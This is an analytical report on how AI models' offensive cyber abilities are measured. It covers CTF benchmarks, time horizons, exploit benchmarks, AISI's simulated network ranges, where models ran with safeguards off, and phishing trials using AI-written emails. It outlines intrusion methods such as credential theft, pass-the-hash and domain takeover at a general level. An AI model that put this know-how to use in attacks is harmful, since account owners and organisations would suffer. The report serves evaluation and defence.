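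OpenAI has reported a similarly fast rise on its own CTFs. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. The second model is specialized for long programming jobs, so the comparison probably overstates how much general-purpose models improved. OpenAI didn't publish the number of tasks or attempts, and its percentages can't be compared with AISI's.

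Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI attributed much of the recent progress to models working for longer without supervision, which it said was making brute-force attacks possible. Persistence helps much more in a CTF, where a model can try one approach after another without penalty, than at a live login page that limits failed attempts.

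### Time horizons

Percentages from different suites are hard to compare because the tasks differ in difficulty. A time horizon expresses the result as a length of task instead, measured in the time a skilled person would need. Testers first estimate that time for every task. They then run the model and fit a curve to its successes and failures, usually a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length:

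p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The value h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit uses the values of h and b that make the observed results most probable.

If the best fit for a model is h = 120 minutes and b = 1, its odds of success are 120/t. The odds are 4 to 1 on a 30-minute task (an 80% chance), 1 to 1 on a two-hour task (50%) and 1 to 4 on an eight-hour task (20%). The model's 50% time horizon is therefore two hours, and its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. If success fell more steeply, with b = 2, the 50% horizon would still be two hours but the 80% horizon would be one hour. A time horizon is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states the success rate.

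AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite and the model is limited to 2.5 million tokens per task.

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raises the implied growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

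The human timings are the weakest part of the estimate. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those under timed conditions.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and the method stopped giving usable figures for them. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. To estimate a time horizon, testers need tasks long enough for the model to start failing, and AISI's longest takes 12 hours. If a model never fails at 12 hours, a curve that drops at 20 hours fits the results about as well as one that drops at 200, so testers can estimate a minimum horizon but no meaningful maximum. AISI says it could not calculate horizons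 for these models at all without the token limit.

The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a model. GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert CTFs, but it almost never failed on the tasks that take people longest, even with a far smaller token budget. Unless AISI used quite different tasks for the two measurements, some shorter tasks must be harder for the model than the longest ones. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

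### Known flaws in real software

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the component of Chrome and Edge that runs the code in web pages. V8 is a difficult target, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws. The model receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so it doesn't have to find a new flaw. It has 300 turns to build an attack that uses the flaw.

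Lee and Brumley score 16 abilities in five levels, because a single pass or fail would hide how far each model got. At the lowest level, the model only has to run the faulty code. It must then make the program misbehave, gain control over memory inside V8's protective sandbox, and extend that control beyond the sandbox. At the top level, it takes over the program and runs code of its own choosing. Software checks each ability. For example, it tests whether a model can read protected memory by placing a new random number there and checking whether the exploit returns it.

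The eight publicly available models reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw and often caused a crash. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox. It did so on one flaw, and ran its own code there only when it used OpenAI's command-line tool. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. Many older tests count a crash as a successful exploit, so they would have made the gap between the public models and Mythos Preview look much smaller than it was.

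Four months later, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on the public benchmark when run without the safeguards in its public version, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). The software flaws used in the benchmark were already public, and OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have encountered them in training, so it built a newer version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that set.

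Astra's result may have fallen from 100% to 39% partly because the newer flaws are harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised. The 39% is the better estimate of what Astra could do with a newly published flaw. While working on the newer set, Astra also found and used two zero-days (flaws unknown to V8's makers), which knowledge of old flaws can't explain.

Another of OpenAI's tests, SRE-Bench, shows why extra attempts don't always help. It measures reverse engineering, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of its tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four. Sol evidently solved some tasks reliably and had almost no chance on others. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so very few of the tasks were too hard for it.

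### Real systems with no planted flaw

In ExploitBench, the tester tells the model where the flaw is. Irregular, a security company that helped AISI build its harder CTFs, designed a benchmark that withholds this information. *FrontierCyber* describes tasks on real phones, databases, browsers and other software, with many of their normal defences in place. Irregular sets the starting position and the goal, such as reading a protected file, and the model must find its own route. The flag is a hidden value that becomes visible only when the model reaches the goal.

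Because nobody has planted a flaw, nobody knows beforehand how hard a task is or whether it has a solution. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as how strong the defences are and how thoroughly other researchers have examined the software. Real systems also change as their makers fix flaws and publish the details, so Irregular compares two models only if it tests them on the same version of the benchmark at the same time.

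In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber and two other suites. One has 22 short tasks that test single skills. The other, CyScenarioBench, has ten multi-stage attacks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
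| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber: Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber: Elite | 0% | 0% |

Across FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks and Sol solved 34. The total is more informative than the score for any one difficulty band, because the predicted difficulties were only roughly right. Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium tasks, and Sol's results were almost the same on all three lower bands.

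Astra has improved at the other skills but not at evasion, the skill of avoiding detection. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password but sets off an alarm may lose the account within minutes, so this weakness could matter a great deal against a company that monitors its logins but would matter much less against one that does not.

Some of the flaws Astra found relate fairly directly to accounts. One, in a widely used database system, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server and read its data. If the database held a website's user records, the attacker could copy the password hashes and start guessing offline. Another flaw let a phone app that could read text messages also change or delete them. Such an app could already see login codes sent by text, but the flaw might also let it hide a warning about a new login.

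Irregular reports that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, meaning systems patched and configured to resist attack. OpenAI, however, reports that in tests led by its experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath, which contributed to the company's decision to rate the model's cyber capability as Critical. The two findings may not conflict, because the companies chose different targets and "hardened" has no standard definition. In Irregular's browser example, the testers had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so Astra would have needed another flaw to take over an ordinary browser.

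### From a solved task to a stolen account

Solving a task is stronger evidence that a model can break into accounts when fewer steps separate the task from logging in. In the command-history task, the model finds a working password and uses it. On a real machine, the same skill would be enough to take over an account that has no second factor. An attacker with a V8 exploit still has to get a victim to open a malicious page, escape the browser's remaining defences, find a session token and use it before it expires.

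CTFs also guarantee that a solution exists, so it is worth the model's time to keep searching. An intruder has no such guarantee. Most real command logs contain no password, and an intruder has to decide when to give up and look elsewhere. FrontierCyber is more realistic in this respect, but it doesn't yet cover everything that protects an account. Irregular's plans for future tasks include rate limits, alerts and movement between machines with different credentials.

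High scores on single skills don't guarantee success when an attack requires many of them. A model that completes each of five steps 90% of the time would complete all five in only 59% of attempts, if it had one try at each step and the failures were independent. In practice a model can often retry a failed step, although on a live account each retry risks a lockout or an alarm. Astra, for example, succeeded in every attempt at the short network tasks but in only 59% of attempts at the multi-stage scenarios. Some of that gap may arise because the individual steps in the scenarios are harder. AISI's cyber ranges test combinations of skills directly.

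## Attacks on simulated company networks

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken the defences of a much better protected network in every run that finished. These are the most important controlled results on account compromise, because an intruder who controls a Windows domain can reset the password of every user in it. How far they apply to real companies depends on details such as where the model starts and whether anyone tries to stop it.

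### How a range works

In AISI's earlier ranges, experts planted weaknesses in a network of virtual machines and arranged them in a chain, so that completing each step gives the attacker what the next one requires. The model starts with access to the network, so its score doesn't measure whether it could get in by phishing an employee or getting through a firewall.

The best-known range is The Last Ones, where the goal is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this involves scouting the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

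As in a CTF, the model types commands into a terminal, here on a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with the standard security-testing tools. One attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can process at once, so the testers' software condenses the earlier part of the record as the attempt goes on. The model can therefore lose track of a password it found hours before, which rarely happens in a short CTF.

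Many of the stages depend on credentials found in earlier ones. Exploiting a flaw typically gives the model access to one machine, with only the permissions of the program or user it has taken over. To go further, it needs a credential that another machine will accept. It has to search for passwords, keys and hashes, work out whose they are and find out what each account is allowed to do. One of those accounts may give access to a second machine that holds the credentials of somebody more senior. The command-log task described earlier, in which a model looks for one password in a long file, covers only one round of this process, whereas a range requires the model to repeat it several times and decide which credentials are worth pursuing.

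Counting steps gives a model partial credit, which is useful as long as no model finishes the whole attack. But the steps are not equally hard. A model that gets six steps further than earlier models may have run six minor commands, or it may have overcome one obstacle that stopped all of them and then completed five easy steps. Milestones are coarser but easier to interpret because each marks a recognisable stage, from reconnaissance (the first) to control of the whole network (the ninth). A chain of steps can also hide a model's abilities, since a model that gets stuck at step 12 scores nothing for step 13, even if it would have found that step easy.

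Resetting the machines between attempts matters as much here as in capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a case in which one AI model built on another model's progress against the same target, saving time and money. In a test, progress left over from an earlier attempt would inflate the later model's score. A real company that cleans up only part of an intrusion also leaves behind progress that a later attacker can use.

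### Results on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The AISI chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows that older models such as GPT-4o soon stop making progress, however many tokens they use. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

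Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly more than the average run by Opus 4.6. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the three runs it completed.

In a chain this long, a small gain in reliability can greatly increase the chance of completing it. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, a success rate of 96.3% per step would give a 30% chance of completing the chain, and 98.4% would give 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can usually retry them, but the arithmetic helps explain how completions can go from none to frequent within a few months.

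AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it at first, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before reaching the industrial equipment, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily reflect weakness with industrial systems. A later saved version of the model became the first to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

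| Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first test | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

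Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each have two different scores on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview's scores differ because AISI used a newer checkpoint in the later test. GPT-5.5's score was reported as two of ten in early coverage, for example on the news site gentic.news, and as three of ten in AISI's later figures. The Decoder's description of the later chart calls the model GPT-5.5-Cyber, so AISI may have tested a different version, but a repeat test or a recount could also explain the change. GPT-5.5's two scores differ by a single attempt, which is too little to matter.

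Each interval in the table gives the range of true success rates that could plausibly have produced the result. For three successes in ten, the range is 6.7% to 65.2%, because a model with a true rate of 6.7% would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of such tests, and a model with a true rate of 65.2% would succeed three or fewer times in only 2.5%. This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval, which assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model has the same chance of success in each.

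With intervals this wide, even the rise from three completions to six is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better at The Last Ones. If two equally good models completed the range nine times in twenty attempts, ten each, their totals would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower also suggest that the newer checkpoint improved, but not conclusively. If both checkpoints had ten attempts at that range and were equally good, one of them would get all three completions by chance about a fifth of the time.

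Ten attempts are enough to show that AI models can take over a network like this, since even one complete run through 32 dependent steps could not happen by luck. The exact success rate also matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, a model would have about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. On a real network, however, each failure might alert the defenders, whereas these ranges had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

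According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, a run with the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which makes repeated attempts fairly affordable. The same article reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full simulation. The Last Ones was becoming too easy for comparing the best models, and AISI had begun to build harder ranges.

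### Zero Energy

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a US security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on cyber defence, reviewed the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC found no complete route to the goal. AISI had not planted one either, which is the most important difference from The Last Ones.

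The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate use, management and research. A forest is a group of one or more domains under common administration. An administrator of one forest has no automatic rights in another, so an intruder who took over the corporate forest would still have to find a way into the research forest.

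Several of the network's defences target the methods intruders use to collect and reuse credentials. The company reserves a workstation for privileged administration. Administrators who log in only from that machine don't leave their password hashes in the memory of ordinary ones. Computers on the network sign or encrypt their internal traffic, which makes it harder for an intruder to intercept a login and use it on another server. The network also has single sign-on and endpoint protection (software on each machine that looks for malicious activity and tries to block it).

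The models started on a Kali Linux machine with access to the network but no domain credentials, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). To succeed, they had to recover the NT hash of the built-in Administrator account in the research domain. AISI told them this objective and gave them no other guidance. In a network that accepts NTLM logins, an intruder could log in with the hash without cracking it, a technique called "pass the hash". Because the hash is a 128-bit value, it also works as a flag, a string that proves the attack succeeded.

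| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A perfect record in 12 runs doesn't imply a success rate of 100%. If the true rate is p, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹², which is 1 in 4,096 for a rate of 50%, about 7% for 80%, and 2.5% for 73.5%. By the same standard as before, GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this range is at least about 74%. For GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs, the lower limit is about 72%. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one more GPT-6 Astra run. Counting that run as a failure would reduce the limit to 62%.

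These limits are high enough to separate the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if Sol had only ten attempts, failing all ten would put its true success rate below about 31%. Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones, so being able to follow a chain of planted weaknesses was evidently not enough for a network without such a chain.

The Astra models treated the task more like research. Help Net Security, quoting AISI's technical report, describes them forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned on different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The design of those ranges may partly explain this, since a model has little reason to invent a method when standard tools can exploit a planted weakness.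 However, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in Zero Energy, where it had the same reason to invent a method as the Astra models.

Without a planted route, it is harder to estimate how long a human expert would need. AISI could estimate 20 expert hours for The Last Ones because the network's designers knew every step. Nobody knew beforehand how to solve Zero Energy, so there were no known steps to time. The location of the weaknesses also matters, because a weakness in Windows or another widely used product would put many companies at risk, while one in the way these particular machines were connected might exist nowhere else.

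GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the test took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) explains in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. This was the run behind several headlines that the model had cracked the test in five hours. The median run took almost three times as long and used 73.1 million tokens, which would have fitted within the budget for The Last Ones. Dividing each model's median cost by its median time gives about $11 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model was cheaper because it finished sooner.

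AISI reported results on Zero Energy only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other companies' models later. Because the test did not compare the Astra models with Mythos Preview, it does not support the claim in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the Astra models are far more capable at finding attack paths, though they may well be better.

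### How the set-up affected the result

Some of the conditions in Zero Energy made the attack easier than it would be on a real network, and others made it harder.

| Condition | Likely effect on the models' success |
|---|---|
| Router error that exposed internal systems | easier |
| Credential Guard switched off | easier |
| Software patches from before September 2026 | easier than in a fully patched network |
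| No security staff watching or responding | easier |
| No cloud identity service | unclear |
| No real users and no neglected old systems | harder |
| No internet access | harder |
| No human guiding the model | harder |
| Model safeguards switched off | easier than for a member of the public |

The router error is the most awkward of these. AISI meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router accepted connections that only appeared to come from inside. This let the models reach protected services and domain controllers (the servers that run a domain and store its accounts) from the start. Mathur quotes AISI as describing their starting position as "assumed compromise", although they still had no login. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could have got in from outside.

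The error weakens the comparison with The Last Ones less, because that range also begins after an intruder has gained access. It also didn't make Zero Energy easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. But according to Diario TI, AISI's review missed the error, which weakens the claim that the network had no known way in. The review may have missed other faults too, and one is enough for a capable attacker. Real networks also contain unnoticed mistakes, so in that respect the range was more realistic than AISI intended. AISI plans to isolate the next version better and to test models starting both outside and inside the network.

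Credential Guard is a Windows feature that keeps certain credentials in a protected part of a computer's memory, where an intruder who controls the machine can't easily copy them. AISI switched it off, along with the wider security system it belongs to, because it did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Switching it off would have helped a model that collected hashes from one computer's memory to log in to another. It would have mattered less in the final step, because a domain controller keeps the target hash in its account database, which Credential Guard doesn't protect.

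The age of the patches probably matters less than it might seem, because many companies are slow to install updates. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the machines were at least two months behind. A well-run company would have installed the missing fixes, some of which might have blocked a route that the models used. But in the Verizon data discussed earlier, organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws known to be under active attack.

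The lack of security staff is a more serious limitation. Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, unlike The Last Ones, but no team investigated alerts, shut down suspicious accounts or disconnected machines. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, and a typical GPT-6 Astra run lasted almost two days. Analysts on duty around the clock would have had many chances to notice the attack, but staff working office hours might have missed one that began on a Friday evening. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Diario TI, he also warned that detecting such an attack helps only if defenders react in time.

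Irregular's evasion scores suggest that GPT-6 Astra is weak at avoiding detection. But Irregular measured evasion in short tasks, and neither result shows how a model would behave if a defender locked it out halfway through an intrusion. RAND recommends that testers add active defenders to their simulated networks for this reason. Such a test would be hard to design because the score would depend on the defenders' skill as well as the model's.

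The effect of leaving out cloud services is hard to predict. Most organisations now use a cloud provider to manage logins, and AISI acknowledges that an entirely on-premises network is unusual. A cloud login service can require a second factor and flag logins from unfamiliar locations, which would make an intruder's work harder. But it also issues session tokens that an intruder can steal and adds permissions that administrators can set incorrectly. Zero Energy provides no evidence on whether a model that is good at attacking Windows domains would be better or worse at attacking these services.

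Real users would probably have helped the models, because people reuse passwords, keep them in shared folders and click on links. The simulated network had no users, and it also had no forgotten servers or old accounts left open. Haigh said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, and that it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Haigh's judgement is based on the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters, and no test has measured that share.

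AISI says that better agent software or a larger budget could have improved the models' performance, so it regards the results as a minimum. No person steered the models, and they had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up or download tools. However, they only had to recover one hash. A real intruder would still have to find the research data, copy it out of the network and keep access in the meantime, though much of that is easier than the earlier steps for someone who already controls the domain.

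AISI switched off the safeguards and asked the models to carry out the attack, so the result doesn't show what the public version permits or what the models do without being asked.

The intervals above also don't account for differences between networks. All 23 successful runs were on the same network, with the same router error and the same missing protections. Repeating the attack shows how reliably a model can solve Zero Energy, but very little about what fraction of other hardened networks it could solve. If Zero Energy were a random draw from all such networks, one success in one draw would give a 95% interval from 2.5% to 100%. Attacking ten different networks once each would narrow that range much more than attacking the same network 100 times, although each network takes five months to build.

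### Branching scenarios and practice networks

Irregular, the company that tested GPT-6 Astra, uses attack trees to score long attacks. An attack tree starts from the goal and branches into the ways of reaching it, and each branch specifies what must be in place before a step can work. To read a database, for example, an attacker might need either a flaw in the database software or an administrator's account, and getting the account might require access to the administrator's computer. With a tree, testers can follow a model that abandons one route and tries another. A fixed list of steps is less suited to this, because a model that finds a shortcut may skip steps it could easily have done.

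Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* justifies this design by noting that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between branches or recover from their own mistakes. This suggests that scores on single tasks overstate what a model can do in a full attack, although Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk of a real operation. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores on the short network tasks and on the scenarios fits the first interpretation better.

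An average over ten scenarios is also hard to interpret without knowing each one's difficulty. A model could score about 60% by always solving six scenarios and never solving the other four, or by having a 60% chance on each. An attacker who can choose targets would be more dangerous with the first model, because its successes are predictable. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes a method for scoring whole operations, which it says can take an expert weeks or months of guided effort. By comparison, The Last Ones takes about 20 expert hours.

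Academic researchers often use ready-made practice networks, which are much cheaper than building a range. One is Game of Active Directory, a free network of deliberately vulnerable Windows machines that security professionals train on. Language model agents that started inside the network have compromised accounts there without human help. The network runs real Windows software, so the same action can have different results between runs, as it can in a company.

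On a network like this, testers can count the accounts that a model compromises. This measures account compromise more directly than counting steps does, and it includes accounts reached by routes that nobody foresaw. But thirty ordinary employees' accounts may be worth less to an intruder than one administrator's. The count can also jump from a handful to the whole company, because a model that controls a domain controller can copy the password hashes of every user in the domain. A score is therefore more informative if it also includes the highest level of permission that the model reached.

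Enthusiasts have published detailed solutions to Game of Active Directory, so a good score on it, as on old CTFs, could reflect memory as well as skill. A good score on Zero Energy is unlikely to reflect memory, because nobody had solved it before the models did.

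## Trials with human participants

AISI's ranges had no users, so AISI could not use them to test whether AI can trick an employee into giving up a password. Researchers study that by sending phishing messages to real people. Other researchers test whether AI helps people carry out an attack, or compare AI agents with professional hackers on the same network. In the phishing trials, AI wrote personalised emails for a few cents each, and many people clicked on them. There is much less evidence on how much the models of 2026 help people break into accounts.

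### Phishing by email

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The participants gave their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The team did not mention phishing or say it would record clicks, because a warning would have changed how people behaved. A university ethics board had reviewed the plan, and the team explained the deception afterwards.

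The team randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25. In the control group, which received an adapted spam email, 12% clicked the link. In the second group, which received an email written by human experts, 54% did. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an individual email. The click rate was 54% when the tool worked alone and 56% when a person could correct its work.

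The tie between AI and experts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups were so small that the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points, and because the experts wrote a single email for their whole group while the AI tailored each one. The trial shows more clearly that AI saves labour. The team took about 34 minutes per person to research and write an email by hand, and the tool did it for about four cents. The trial appeared in a journal in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, but the AI's emails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

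*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, run as part of the phishing training at TU Braunschweig, a German university. The training is compulsory, so none of the 7,741 employees gave individual consent or could opt out. The staff council and data protection officers approved the plan, and the employees knew that an exercise was coming but not when.

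The team's system searched the web for each email address and found public information on 4,010 employees. Most of them received an AI-personalised email. For a random 100, a phishing researcher wrote the email by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing. Everyone else received a generic message.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
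| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for the AI's personalised emails, but they divided by emails sent in that row and by emails delivered in the others. Dividing by emails delivered gives 10.4%. They conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. However, most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who may differ in other ways. Among employees with public information, generic emails had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6% depending on the group, or about 6% on average. The fairer comparison is therefore between 6% and 10.4%, which is less than a twofold increase.

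The human writer did more than twice as well as the AI, whereas Heiding's team found a tie. The models probably explain part of the difference. Czybik's team used small open-weight models that it could run on its own hardware, partly to protect the employees' privacy. The 24.2% also reflects the skill of a single expert. Neither trial tested a 2026 frontier model, so neither shows whether AI now writes better phishing emails than people do.

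More information about a person did not make the AI's emails more effective. Employees with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the rest. The team found that when the model had a lot of material, it paraphrased more and strayed from the person's work, which made the emails vaguer. These employees may also be more careful, since they clicked slightly less on generic emails too, although that difference could be due to chance.

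We can infer little about the emails themselves from the gap between click rates of 54% in one trial and 10% in the other, because Heiding's participants had signed up for tailored messages and the university's employees had been told to watch for phishing. An attacker's click rate in an ordinary company could fall between these rates or outside them.

### From a click to a stolen account

Both teams counted a click on a link as success, and neither asked for a password. Heiding's link led to a survey, and Czybik's led to a training page. Collecting real passwords would have exposed participants to the harm being studied, and logging in to their accounts would have been even harder to justify.

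A click rate overstates account loss because, after the click, the victim must still enter a working password, and the attacker must get past any second factor and log in before somebody notices and resets the account. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 emails and 1,000 people click. If 400 of them enter their password, a second factor protects 300 of those, and the company resets half of the remaining 100 accounts in time, the attacker gets 50 accounts. The click rate is 10%, but the loss rate is 0.5%. The figures for what happens after the click are invented for illustration, and neither trial measured them.

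It is also unclear whether doubling the clicks would double the losses. The extra people who click on a more persuasive email might readily type their passwords, or they might be cautious and leave at the login page. Researchers could partly answer this with an imitation login page that records only whether someone typed something and discards the text, though this wouldn't test whether an attacker could get past the second factor.

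The trials may also understate how well phishing works. In Heiding's trial, 41 of the 101 participants neither clicked nor claimed their reward within a week, and some may never have read the email. The warning at TU Braunschweig probably lowered its click rates. Losing even one account can badly harm a company, so 50 in 10,000 is hardly reassuring. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of Czybik's team work, advises organisations to assume, when planning, that phishers will get into some accounts.

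### Surveys, phone calls and long conversations

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested phishing emails that mention a colleague and a shared project. Sending emails this personal could have caused trouble in real workplaces, so the researchers told 180 working adults in the US that the emails were simulated phishing and asked how convincing they were. GPT-4o wrote the emails with four levels of detail, from the workplace alone to the name of a colleague.

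Each extra level raised the rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds of choosing "open the link" by 28%. If 20% of people chose to open the least personal email, raising the odds by 28% three times would bring that to about 34%. The participants knew that every email was fake and that no link worked, so these percentages can't be read as click rates. The survey's advantage is that people explained their answers. Details that matched their routine made an email more believable, but a wrong detail or an unusual way of making the request made it look fake.

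Voice phishing is harder to test, because the caller has to ask for something and the volunteer has to have something to give away. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* dealt with this by giving volunteers invented information, some of it marked as sensitive, before AI systems phoned them. The 2024 experiment hid the callers' purpose and that they were automated. Using invented information protects volunteers, but they lose nothing by revealing it and may do so more readily than they would reveal their own password. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) examines whether people recognise synthetic voices in such calls. People who recognise an automated caller may still comply, because they may believe it belongs to their bank.

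A fraudster can also build trust over days, which the other trials didn't test because they used a single email. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), participants talked with a partner for a week without knowing whether it was an AI agent or a human operator. They trusted the agent more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, more often than with the human operators'. The study tested romance scams, so it doesn't give a rate for account theft, but a trusted contact is well placed to ask for a login code.

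### Measuring uplift

Researchers measure uplift, the benefit people get from an AI system's help, by randomly assigning volunteers to an AI group or to a control group that has ordinary internet access but no AI. If volunteers chose their own group, those who chose AI might already be more skilled. The control group has internet access because a real attacker would have it, and comparing AI with no help at all would exaggerate the benefit.

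Suppose 100 people in each group try to take over an account on a practice network, and 5 succeed in the control group and 17 in the AI group. The uplift is 17% − 5% = 12 percentage points. The approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/100 + 0.17 × 0.83/100) ≈ 0.085

or 8.5 points, so the true uplift probably lies between 3.5 and 20.5 points. With 25 people in each group the margin would be 17 points, and the same percentages would be compatible with no uplift.

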